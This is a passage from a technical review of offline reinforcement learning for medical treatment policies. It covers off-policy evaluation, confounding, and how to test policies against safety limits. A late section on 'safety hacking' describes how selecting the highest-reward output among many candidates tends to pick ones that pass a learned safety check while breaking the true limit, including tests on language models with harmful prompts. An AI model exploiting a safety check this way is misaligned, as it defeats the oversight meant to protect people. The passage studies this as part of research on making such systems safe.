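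Gottesman and colleagues also measured 25, out of a test set of 3,855, but the two figures agree by coincidence. They counted every patient with a weight above zero, and the formula would give a smaller number unless all those weights were equal. Short stays are easier to match, and the matching patients stayed for 3.7 steps on average instead of 13. The estimate therefore depended on a small and unusual group of patients.

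Rhee's study of stroke drugs had similar problems, as did *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, which trained a policy to dose a sedative.

| Policy and test data | Patients or admissions | Effective sample size | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, learned policy | 3,855 | 25 | 0.6% |
| Sepsis, clinicians' most common action in each state | 3,855 | 167 | 4.3% |
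| Stroke, learned policy | 44,894 | About 94 | 0.21% |
| Delirium, internal test data | 2,531 | 3.33 | 0.13% |
| Delirium, external test data | 274 | 8.00 | 2.92% |

Rhee recommends an effective sample size of at least 10% before relying on importance sampling. None of these policies reaches 10%, including the sepsis policy that always follows the clinicians' most common choice.

In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) increase overlap by evaluating a softened policy that follows the learned recommendation 90% of the time and the clinicians' habits the other 10%. A disagreement multiplies the weight by 0.1 instead of zero. However, the resulting score is for the softened policy, which partly copies the clinicians.

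The effective sample size can be large even when the data contain no examples of the policy's action for an entire group of patients. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients are severely ill and the rest are mildly ill, and clinicians treat every severe patient but only 20% of the mild ones. To evaluate a policy of never treating anyone, importance sampling uses the 400 untreated mild patients, each with a weight of 1.25. The effective sample size is 400, although the data contain no untreated severe patients.

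Developers can detect the gap by checking the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.5 here because half the patients have no untreated counterpart. Some versions of importance sampling divide by the sum of the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but hides the gap unless the developer checks the average separately.

### When estimators disagree

*Fitted Q-evaluation* trains a separate value estimate for the finished policy, using the recorded rewards and the actions that the policy would choose next. It uses all the records without weighting them, so its results vary less than those of weighted methods, but it has to extrapolate wherever the policy chooses actions that are rare in the data.

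In the delirium study, the two methods ranked the learned policy and the clinicians in opposite orders on the internal test data. Fitted Q-evaluation gave the learned policy a value of 0.390 and the clinicians −0.051. Importance sampling gave the learned policy −0.475 and the clinicians 0.283, but the 95% confidence interval for the learned policy, −3.197 to 1.222, is too wide to contradict the first result. The interval from fitted Q-evaluation is narrow, 0.361 to 0.420, but it is not much more reassuring, because it may not include errors from extrapolation.

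In a broader comparison, Gottesman and colleagues randomly split their sepsis data 50 times, each time training a policy on 80% of the patients and evaluating it on the rest. They estimated each policy's value using four versions of importance sampling and a prediction from a model of the patients. Survival earned +100 and death −100, so no policy's value could fall outside that range.

The two versions that did not divide by the sum of the weights gave values many orders of magnitude too large. The two versions that divided by the sum gave more believable values, but these still varied widely from one split to another. The patient model's predictions varied much less but were far too optimistic.

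One of the believable versions was *doubly robust*, meaning it uses importance weights to correct a model's prediction. It favoured the learned policy over the clinicians, but the version without a model showed no clear advantage. A developer who reported only the doubly robust result would have missed how much of the apparent improvement came from an optimistic model.

### Implausible values and unstable policies

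The patient model predicted a value of about 70, which is inside the possible range but still implausible. With a discount factor of 0.95, the usual 13-step stay and a death rate of m, the value should be roughly

$$V \approx 0.95^{13} \times 100\,(1-2m)$$

With the actual death rate of 21%, the formula gives about 30, close to the estimate for the clinicians. With no deaths, it gives about 51. To reach 70, every patient would have to survive and the usual stay would have to fall to about seven steps. The calculation is approximate because stays vary in length, but it shows that the model predicted more than better treatment could plausibly achieve.

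A less extreme error could pass this check. For example, a predicted value of 45 is below the ceiling but implies a death rate of about 6%. Converting the value into a death rate lets clinicians judge whether the predicted improvement is believable.

Developers can also compare the learner's own value estimate with one from fitted Q-evaluation. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that the learner's estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee advises against interpreting the learner's estimates alone if they are at least twice as large. Wanjari's claim that a sepsis policy improves on clinicians relies on this weaker evidence, an average advantage of 0.0138 in the learner's own estimates.

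Another useful check is to retrain the policy. If the retrained policies recommend clearly different treatments for the same patient, the records alone probably don't determine the recommendation. Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis policies failed this check, agreeing on only 26% of treatment choices, or 14% with more patient groups.

Some disagreement between reruns may be harmless. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that different treatments had similar predicted values in healthier patients, partly because their policy could correct a poor choice an hour later. Reruns are therefore most informative in states where the treatments' predicted values differ substantially. High agreement does not rule out data exploitation, since every rerun can learn the same false pattern.

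### Policies that should score badly

A policy that treats nobody is a useful control, because a sound evaluation should normally rank it below the clinicians. It can wrongly rank above them when severity confounds the data, as in the earlier example, where treatment helps everyone but clinicians treat 80% of severe cases and only 20% of mild ones. In that example, 32.5% of patients die under the clinicians' care, and 37.5% would die if nobody were treated.

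If the records include severity, importance sampling gives each untreated severe patient a weight of 5 and each untreated mild patient a weight of 1.25. It then correctly estimates that 37.5% of patients would die if no one were treated. Without severity, every untreated patient has a weight of 2, and the estimate falls to 24%. Never treating anyone then appears to prevent 85 deaths per 1,000 patients, when it would actually cause 50 additional deaths.

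With real data, too, one of the estimators that Gottesman and colleagues tested gave the never-treat policy a higher score than all the others, including the learned one. As with the AI Clinician, that score came only from untreated patients, who were healthier to begin with.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test on sepsis records. They compared ten policies using nine measures, 13 patient groups and three rewards, with five random seeds for each combination, for a total of 17,550 evaluations.

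The next table shows some results for one of the rewards, which subtracts an early-warning score at each step and another point for death. Values closer to zero are better. Agreement with clinicians ranges from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Importance sampling | Doubly robust | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline called "weight" | −3.78 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
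| Random treatment | −3.84 | −0.35 | 0.20 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 | 0.33 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 | 0.31 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 | 0.20 |
| Maximum dose of both drugs | −4.62 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Clinicians' recorded return | −4.39 | −4.39 | |

Importance sampling scored random treatment above the clinicians, and its two highest scores went to policies that rarely agreed with the clinicians. The doubly robust method ranked all ten policies above the clinicians and placed giving everyone the maximum dose second. A developer who tested only the deep Q-network could have used either method to report an improvement over clinicians.

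Part of the problem is that researchers have to estimate clinicians' probabilities of choosing each treatment. Luo and colleagues found that the errors tend to be largest for small probabilities, which also produce the largest weights. If the true probability of a treatment is 4% but the estimate is 1%, the weight is four times too large. After three such steps, it is 64 times too large. Recalibrating the model of clinicians' choices made extreme weights even larger.

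With a reward based only on survival, the trained policies generally scored better than the untrained baselines, so the baselines did not always score higher. Controls therefore need to use the same reward, patients and estimator as the policy under test.

More recently, Alif and colleagues found a similar problem in the ICU-Sepsis benchmark, where researchers can calculate every policy's score exactly. Random treatment had a survival rate of 78.0%, almost the same as the clinicians' 78.2%, because the benchmark treats any poorly recorded action as the average of the well-recorded ones. If it instead treats those actions as always fatal, survival falls to 0.8% with random treatment and 41.6% with the clinicians' policy.

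Alif and colleagues recommend reporting a range for each policy instead of a single score. They call one policy better only if its lowest possible score exceeds the other's highest. Without any assumption about poorly recorded actions, this rule settled 6.6% of the comparisons that such actions could affect. Assuming that these actions have no hidden benefit raised the share to 46.3%.

The researchers then tested the ranges on a sepsis simulator with known answers. When they used the exact transition probabilities for the well-recorded actions, none of the 152,237 comparisons settled under that assumption was wrong. When they instead estimated those probabilities from simulated records, as a real benchmark requires, 10.6% were wrong.

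Another control is to train a policy on a zero or reversed reward, as Li and colleagues did with simulated robots. If this policy scores about as well as the one trained on the intended reward, the intended reward probably contributed little to the latter's score. In medicine, similar scores could result from either the data or the estimator.

A learned policy must beat the controls, but doing so does not rule out exploitation. Training favors treatments with inflated value estimates, whereas a random policy chooses treatments without regard to those estimates. The learned policy can therefore exploit an error that has little effect on any of the controls.

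### Errors from processing the records

All these tests can miss an error that researchers introduced while preparing the data. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) studied this in *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, using a simple navigation game and the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator.

In the diabetes task, a competent but imperfect controller changed the insulin rate at irregular intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers recorded 10 million steps and made three datasets from them. The first kept the original decision times, the second treated every 10-minute step as a new decision, and the third averaged the data over two or four hours. They trained each learning method 50 times on each dataset and tested the policies on six virtual patients not used in training.

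With the original timing, the two Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the controller that had produced the data. Their results were worse with ten-minute decisions, worse again with two-hour averages, and worst with four-hour averages.

Fitted Q-evaluation did not detect the failure on averaged data. It predicted that the policies would perform 1.5 to 3 times as well as the original controller, on a scale where random treatment scores zero. In the simulator, they only matched the controller or did worse. Predictions from the other two datasets were reasonably accurate.

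The evaluation failed because it used the same averaged records as the learner. Averaging can turn a short burst of insulin into a small, steady increase that the patient never received. Both the learner and the evaluator then attribute the patient's response to that increase.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the data. For the original timing, Frost and colleagues used a version of Q-learning that accounts for the varying gaps between decisions, so the algorithm differed as well. They also did not test importance sampling or a clinical task with a fixed list of doses, both common in sepsis research.

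Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on real sepsis records. With a fixed model of the clinicians' choices, the one-hour and two-hour policies had the best and most stable results overall. The pattern changed when they used a different model during training. Without a simulator, they could not check which estimates were right.

Shorter time steps preserve more detail but reduce overlap. An 80-hour record contains 20 four-hour steps or 80 one-hour steps, and each extra step is another chance for the policy's action to differ from the clinician's. Sun and Tang capped each patient's weight at 1.438 to the power of the number of steps. That allows a weight of about 1,400 after 20 steps and about 4 trillion after 80, so the cap hardly restricts the longest records.

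They also tested each policy on records with a different step length from the one used in training, and other developers could do the same. If a policy's advantage disappears when the step length changes, the advantage may have come from how the records were processed.

### Confounding that support tests cannot catch

A policy can have ample support, good overlap and a plausible value, and still be wrong because of confounding. The sepsis models trained by Nanayakkara and colleagues consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Clinicians gave these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. The researchers point out that the training data did not include decisions to stop life-prolonging treatment. Checking whether the models agreed with one another could not reveal this omission.

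In Alif and colleagues' sepsis simulator, 43.7% of the settled comparisons were wrong when the data omitted whether patients had diabetes, compared with 7.5% when the data included it. Poorly recorded actions could not explain the difference, because they contributed almost nothing to the best policy's value.

Sensitivity analysis partly addresses the problem of hidden factors that influence treatment and outcome. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* explains that the developer sets a limit on how strong this influence could be, then calculates the range of values the policy could have. A narrow range supports the estimate, while a wide one means the developer needs better data.

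In the 500 misleading insulin records from the dosing example, patients on the very high dose averaged 20 hours in range, against 15 on the medium dose. Suppose a share x of all patients would get only 5 hours on the very high dose, and that doctors knew not to give it to them. The dose's true average over all patients would then be 20 − 15x hours, which is below 15 if x is more than one third. x cannot be estimated from the records, but clinicians may be able to say whether a hidden group that large is plausible.

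A popular summary of this kind is the *E-value*, which measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. Rhee's stroke policy had a very high E-value, 18.4, even though most of its apparent gain came from a reward that gave credit for a good prognosis. The E-value could not reveal this problem because it concerns only factors absent from the data.

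Rhee's approximate E-value has another weakness. It depends on the gain divided by its standard error, so it rises as the estimate becomes more precise, even if the gain stays the same. A large confounded dataset could therefore appear more resistant to confounding than a small one.

Developers can also repeat the analysis with a different outcome or method. When Rhee used disability at one year instead of at three months, the gain adjusted for prognosis in the same way fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. A separate analysis without reinforcement learning found no significant reduction in repeat strokes for any of the treatments compared.

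Pace and colleagues' method can make a policy more cautious about hidden factors. To find out whether such a factor is distorting the estimate, researchers would have to record it or assign the treatments at random.

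## How to detect a policy that breaks safety limits

A policy can earn its predicted reward and still harm patients, so a developer who has ruled out data exploitation still has to test whether the policy breaks safety limits. A single score that combines reward and harm cannot serve as this test, because higher reward can hide greater harm. The developer needs to define each limit separately from the reward and report how often the policy would break it.

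### Writing a limit that someone can check

A usable limit includes a threshold, a duration and a group of patients. For insulin, the limit might be that no more than 1 in 1,000 adults with type 2 diabetes have glucose below 54 mg/dL for 15 minutes or longer during a one-week hospital stay. Without the week, the limit would be ambiguous, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 per day grows to about 7 in 1,000 over seven days.

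The group matters because an average can hide a subgroup at high risk. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) warn of this for drug risks in general in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Suppose one patient in ten has kidney disease and a 0.8% risk of a low, while everyone else has a 0.02% risk. The overall risk is 0.098%, just within the 0.1% limit, but the patients with kidney disease face eight times that limit.

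Thomas and colleagues build this separation into the learning problem. For each limit i, the user supplies a function g_i that is positive when a policy crosses the limit, and an acceptable chance of error δ_i. A learning algorithm a, given data D, must then satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g_i(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta_i$$

The user has to recognise a bad outcome but does not need to know which policies cause it. The allowed chance of error, δ, is separate from the limit on risk to patients. If δ is 5% and the limit is 1 in 1,000, the algorithm may return a policy whose risk exceeds 1 in 1,000 at most 5% of the time. Each limit has its own δ, so with three limits and a δ of 5% for each, the chance of breaking at least one can reach 15%.

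To help detect an unsafe policy, a separately reported harm rate has to measure harm under that policy's decisions. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (2025) reports a harm rate of 1.82% for all recorded steps and 1.15% for steps whose predicted risk fell below a cut-off. The difference suggests that the cut-off picks out safer situations, but both rates are based on the recorded decisions, so they do not measure how much harm the learned policy would cause.

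### Putting an upper bound on the cost

Some limits, such as a maximum dose, concern only the policy's decisions. The developer can run the policy on recorded patients and count the breaches, much as the four-hazard audit of the AI Clinician did. For limits on outcomes, such as low glucose, the developer has to estimate the breaches, because the recorded outcomes followed the clinicians' decisions rather than the policy's.

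Importance sampling can provide this estimate if the developer replaces each patient's return with a cost. Let c_n be 1 if patient n crossed the limit and 0 otherwise, and let w_n be the patient's weight. With N patients, the estimated risk and its approximate upper bound are

$$\hat C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n w_n c_n, \qquad U = \hat C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt N}$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the products w_n c_n, and t comes from Student's t distribution and is about 1.65 for 95% confidence in a large sample. The policy passes only if U, not just the estimate, is within the limit.

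This bound fails for rare harms. If no matching patient crossed the limit, every product is zero, so the estimate, the standard deviation and the upper bound are all zero. The policy then passes, no matter how few patients matched it. Thomas and colleagues suggest the bootstrap, which resamples the records many times, as an alternative, but its upper bound is also zero when every product is zero.

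Bounds that hold for any distribution avoid this error but need far more data. In a line-fitting example by Thomas and colleagues, an algorithm that used such bounds needed about 500,000 records before it returned an answer more often than not, while a version that used the t distribution needed about 1,500. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls high-confidence evaluation "relatively underdeveloped".

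Testing many policies also raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. If 20 unsafe policies each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Thomas and colleagues deal with this by dividing δ among the candidates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) instead splits the data, choosing one candidate on the first part and calculating its upper bound on the second. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns no solution. If a developer keeps testing new candidates on the same second part, the chance that an unsafe one passes rises again.

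### When the records contain no harm

For a harm that never occurs in the matching records, a simpler calculation works. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper bound

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 matching patients, none of whom had an event. If the policy matches the clinicians' decisions from start to finish in only 2% of stays, the developer needs about 150,000 stays in total, and more under less favourable conditions.

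| Condition | Matching stays | All stays, if 2% match |
|---|---|---|
| No events | 3,000 | 150,000 |
| One event | 4,700 | 237,000 |
| No events, 20 candidate policies | 6,000 for each policy | 300,000 |
| No events, in a group with 10% of patients | 3,000 in the group | 1.5 million |

At the same matching rate, the 18,923 sepsis stays that Yan and colleagues used would provide about 380 matches. Even if no events occurred in those matches, the upper bound on the event rate would be 0.8%, eight times the limit. The calculation assumes equal weights, and unequal weights usually reduce the effective sample size. It counts patients rather than hours because 3,000 hours from 30 patients are not 3,000 independent observations.

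*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* used the rule to plan a study of an inhaled painkiller. If none of the 1,250 patients had liver problems, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases, so they added a comparison group. When a harm also occurs under ordinary care, comparing the policy's rate with the clinicians' rate is often more informative than using a fixed bound.

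The rule of three does not account for undetected harms or confounding. A count of zero may mean that harms were missed, since a patient who has four finger-prick tests a day can have several episodes of low blood sugar between tests. Hammad and colleagues describe how confounding can make the safer drug look harmful, because doctors may steer patients at risk of kidney failure towards a drug that is not known to cause it. In the dosing example, the doctors' choices instead made a dangerous dose look safe, with 500 records and no recorded harm.

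### Harm compared with no treatment

The limits described so far count bad outcomes whatever their cause. In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Learning with Harm Constraints*, Chaoge, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead limit the share of people who are worse off with a treatment than they would have been without it. They compare a treatment that helps 70% of people and harms 20% with one that helps 40% and harms nobody. The first has the higher average benefit in their example, but they argue that the second is preferable when the stakes are high.

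No record shows the same person both with and without treatment, so even a randomised trial cannot generally measure this harm rate. Chaoge and colleagues therefore assume that the outcome for a given kind of patient is

$$Y_t = \mu_t + \sigma_t U$$

where t is 1 with treatment and 0 without, μ is the average outcome and σ is its spread. U is a hidden, normally distributed trait, such as resilience, that is the same for a person in both cases. The harm rate is then

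$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_0-\mu_1}{|\sigma_1-\sigma_0|}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. If treatment raises the average outcome by 1 and widens the spread from 1 to 2, the harm rate is 16%. If a person's two outcomes were independent, the same averages and spreads would give 33%. The data cannot show which assumption is right.

The researchers tested the method on one-off treatment decisions with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true harm rates. The table gives results for one dataset, based on 672 children in a study of home visits.

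| Limit on estimated harm | Reward | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,051 | 13.8% |
| 5% | 1,007 | 6.4% |
| 4% | 1,000 | 5.9% |
| 3% | 984 | 5.0% |

The true harm rate exceeded the limit in every constrained row, as it did in the main results for a second dataset. Chaoge and colleagues attribute the excess to estimation error in limited data. Optimisation may add to it, because a learner tends to choose treatments whose harm it has underestimated. Chaoge and colleagues suggest applying the limit to an upper confidence bound but leave that for future work.

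Developers don't need this untestable assumption for every limit. The records show severe lows, so developers can limit how often they happen without knowing what another dose would have done.

### The paired retraining test

In that experiment, adding the 3% limit reduced harm by almost two thirds and reward by only 6%. A developer can run the same comparison on any policy by training it twice, with and without the limit, and keeping the data, reward, algorithm and support rule the same. The developer then checks which decisions changed, how many breaches disappeared and how much the reward fell.

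*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared learners trained with and without safety limits in simulations of robots and highway driving. Those trained without the limits crossed them and earned more reward, while those trained with them complied and earned less. In the driving task, the limits were a top speed of 40 metres per second and a minimum distance of 20 metres from other cars. The researchers chose the robots' thresholds to create a conflict between reward and safety, so the results illustrate such conflicts but don't measure how common they are.

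| Effect of adding the limit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Far fewer breaches, much less reward | The policy earned its reward by crossing the limit |
| Far fewer breaches, slightly less reward | The policy crossed the limit for little gain |
| No change | The policy already complied, or the cost estimate misses its breaches |
| Much less reward, with changes far from the limit | The constrained learner became too cautious or failed to train properly |

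The dosing example shows why "no change" can be misleading. Without a minimum record count, adding the 2% limit does not change the unsafe choice. When both versions require the minimum count, adding the limit changes the choice from the high dose to the medium one, with two fewer hours in range.

In offline learning, both rewards are usually estimates, so a large loss might partly reflect an overestimated reward. Retraining alone can also change a policy's decisions, as it did with Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis policies. The developer should therefore train each version several times and check that the two versions differ more than repeated runs of the same version do.

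A developer can find the states where a limit lowers reward by subtracting the estimated value of the constrained choice from that of the unconstrained one. Roggeveen and colleagues calculated a similar difference, called delta-Q, between a ventilator policy's choice and the physician's. They also restricted finished policies to changing oxygen or airway pressure by one step at a time. Restricting a finished policy is quicker than retraining it, but its value estimates are still calculated as if later choices were unrestricted.

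### Inferring limits that nobody wrote down

Clinicians follow many limits that aren't in any guideline. *Inverse constrained learning* tries to infer these limits from expert behaviour. If experts avoid an action that would have earned a high reward, the method treats the action as probably forbidden. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) develops a three-step version for fixed records and tests it on sepsis treatment.

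1. A model learns from the records to imitate clinicians and predict how patients respond.
2. The researchers set the model a very high target reward and label the courses of treatment it generates as violations.
3. A second model learns a cost that is high for these generated courses and low for the clinicians' own. A constrained learner then trains with this cost.

The labels in the second step are questionable, because a treatment that is better than the clinicians' could also earn a high reward. Fang and colleagues found that most generated actions were within the legal range.

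The main safety test counts "too high" vasopressor doses and "sudden changes" in dose between steps. The table gives doses in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

| | Clinicians | Unconstrained learner | Hand-written cost | Inferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% | 0% | 0% |
| Changes above 0.75 | 2.45% | 21.00% | 0% | 0% |
| Largest dose | Not reported | Not reported | 0.00 | 0.11 |

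The policy with the hand-written cost had no breaches because it gave almost no vasopressor, although the cost applied only to doses above 1. The policy with the inferred cost never gave a dose above 0.11, while Fang and colleagues put typical doses at 0.1 to 0.2. Such a low ceiling could leave patients in severe shock undertreated, although they say this policy is not overly conservative. A test for excessive doses should therefore also count untreated low blood pressure.

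Another result in the paper conflicts with that ceiling. The root-mean-square difference between this policy's vasopressor doses and the clinicians' is 1.13, compared with 0.32 for a policy that never gives the drug. On the same patients and scale, a policy with doses between 0 and 0.11 could differ from the clinicians by at most 0.43.

Fang and colleagues also trained the same learner without a cost. That version still made unsafe recommendations, so the inferred cost probably did change the doses. But the inferred cost added little to the paper's survival measure, the share of survivors among the half of patients whose treatment was closest to the policy's. This share was 51.2% for the older unconstrained learner, 58.9% for the new learner without a cost and 60.0% for the new learner with the inferred cost. Confounding by severity can also affect such agreement scores.

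### When experts break the limits too

The method assumes that clinicians respect the limits it infers, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be untrue. If some of the untreated low blood pressure in the audit of the AI Clinician reflected mistakes, an inferred cost function could fail to penalize those mistakes. An earlier method, in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), requires records with no violations.

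The 2022 benchmark tested what happens when this assumption fails by adding random actions so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert records broke the limit. As the share rose, the learned policies generally broke the limit more often and earned less reward before doing so. Even the most robust of the four methods did considerably worse at 80%. With clean records, the best method overall still broke the limit in 0% to 59% of test runs, depending on the robot.

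Clean records can still be ambiguous. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that different sets of constraints can explain the same behaviour, so these methods look for the smallest set. For example, the records may not show whether clinicians avoided a drug because it was dangerous, expensive or out of stock.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint-learning methods recover the states from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failures themselves. For a car, these include positions from which it can no longer stop before a wall. A constraint learned from a car with good brakes could therefore be too loose for one with poor brakes.

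*OSIL* (2026) infers safety from records marked as non-preferred, so it depends less on faultless experts. But it uses an adjustable weight to balance the inferred cost against imitating high-reward behaviour, so it trades risk against reward without setting a limit on risk.

Given these problems, an inferred limit is most useful as a suggestion for clinicians to review. If they agree with it, the developer can write it down with a threshold, duration and patient group, then test it like any other limit.

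### Safety hacking of learned checks

An inferred cost is one kind of learned safety check, which is a model that estimates whether an action is safe. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) defines *safety hacking* as selecting an output that passes a learned check but breaks the true limit. The very high insulin dose fits this definition, since it passed the check on observed risk even though its true risk was 40%.

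They study a system that generates N candidates, discards those that fail the check and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. Suppose a share ε of the candidates are unsafe but pass, and all of these have higher estimated rewards than any safe candidate. The chance of selecting an unsafe one is then

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

With ε at 1%, the chance is 1% for a single candidate, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. More generally, by the main theorem, if unsafe candidates that pass the check sufficiently outnumber safe ones at the very highest estimated rewards, the chance of selecting an unsafe one approaches 100% as N grows. This can happen even when the check's average error is tiny.

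This pattern is plausible wherever crossing a limit earns more reward. FOCAL, the feasibility method for simulated robots, also filters 16 candidates with a learned check and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. With ε at 1%, the formula would give a 15% chance of an unsafe choice, but this figure is only an illustration because the theorem does not cover repeated step-by-step choices. The glucose shield also depends on a learned forecast, so forecasting errors could let unsafe doses pass.

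Wachi and colleagues tested the effect with 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests to language models. As the number of candidate answers rose from 1 to 256, the share of selected answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4% with one reward model but fell to 6.8% with another. The candidates and the safety check were the same, so the difference came from how the reward models ranked the answers. The researchers used a separate classifier to judge true safety, so its errors affect all these percentages.

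They also prove that staying close to the distribution of candidates that pass the check limits how much selection can magnify the check's errors, but this cannot remove unsafe candidates that already passed. With the second reward model, their cautious method selected unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, more often than taking the highest-scoring answer did.

A check's average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of safety. Developers should ask clinicians to review a sample of the actions the policy selects and a random sample of actions that pass the check. If unsafe actions are more common in the policy's sample, selection is magnifying the check's errors.

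### The order of testing

Support tests have to come first, because a cost estimate doesn't measure safety when the data don't support the policy. In ordinary importance sampling, if a policy matches no recorded patient, every patient gets a weight of zero and the policy's estimated cost is zero. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm rejects a candidate with no matching records, but a policy can still look safe if it matches only a few records and none of them show a violation.

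Once the policy has enough support, the developer can count breaches in its decisions, calculate upper bounds for harmful outcomes and run the paired test. If an upper bound exceeds its limit, the developer cannot conclude from the records that the policy is safe, even if the estimate is low. The developer can then collect more data or restrict the policy to situations the records cover better. Thomas and colleagues argue that a shortage of data does not justify immediately returning to a method without safety guarantees.

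A policy that passes these tests can move to supervised use, where clinicians review each recommendation before acting on it. Staff should record every breach of each limit and every recommendation they reject. Without these records, evaluators can't rule out that good results depended on clinicians blocking the worst doses, a possibility that the 16-patient insulin trial left open.

The rule of three still applies, but each patient who receives the recommended treatment throughout now counts as a match. About 3,000 such patients without an event would support a limit of 1 in 1,000, whereas old records with a 2% matching rate would require 150,000 patients. This bound applies to the policy under clinicians' supervision, so a hospital that later lets the policy act alone would have to start the count again.
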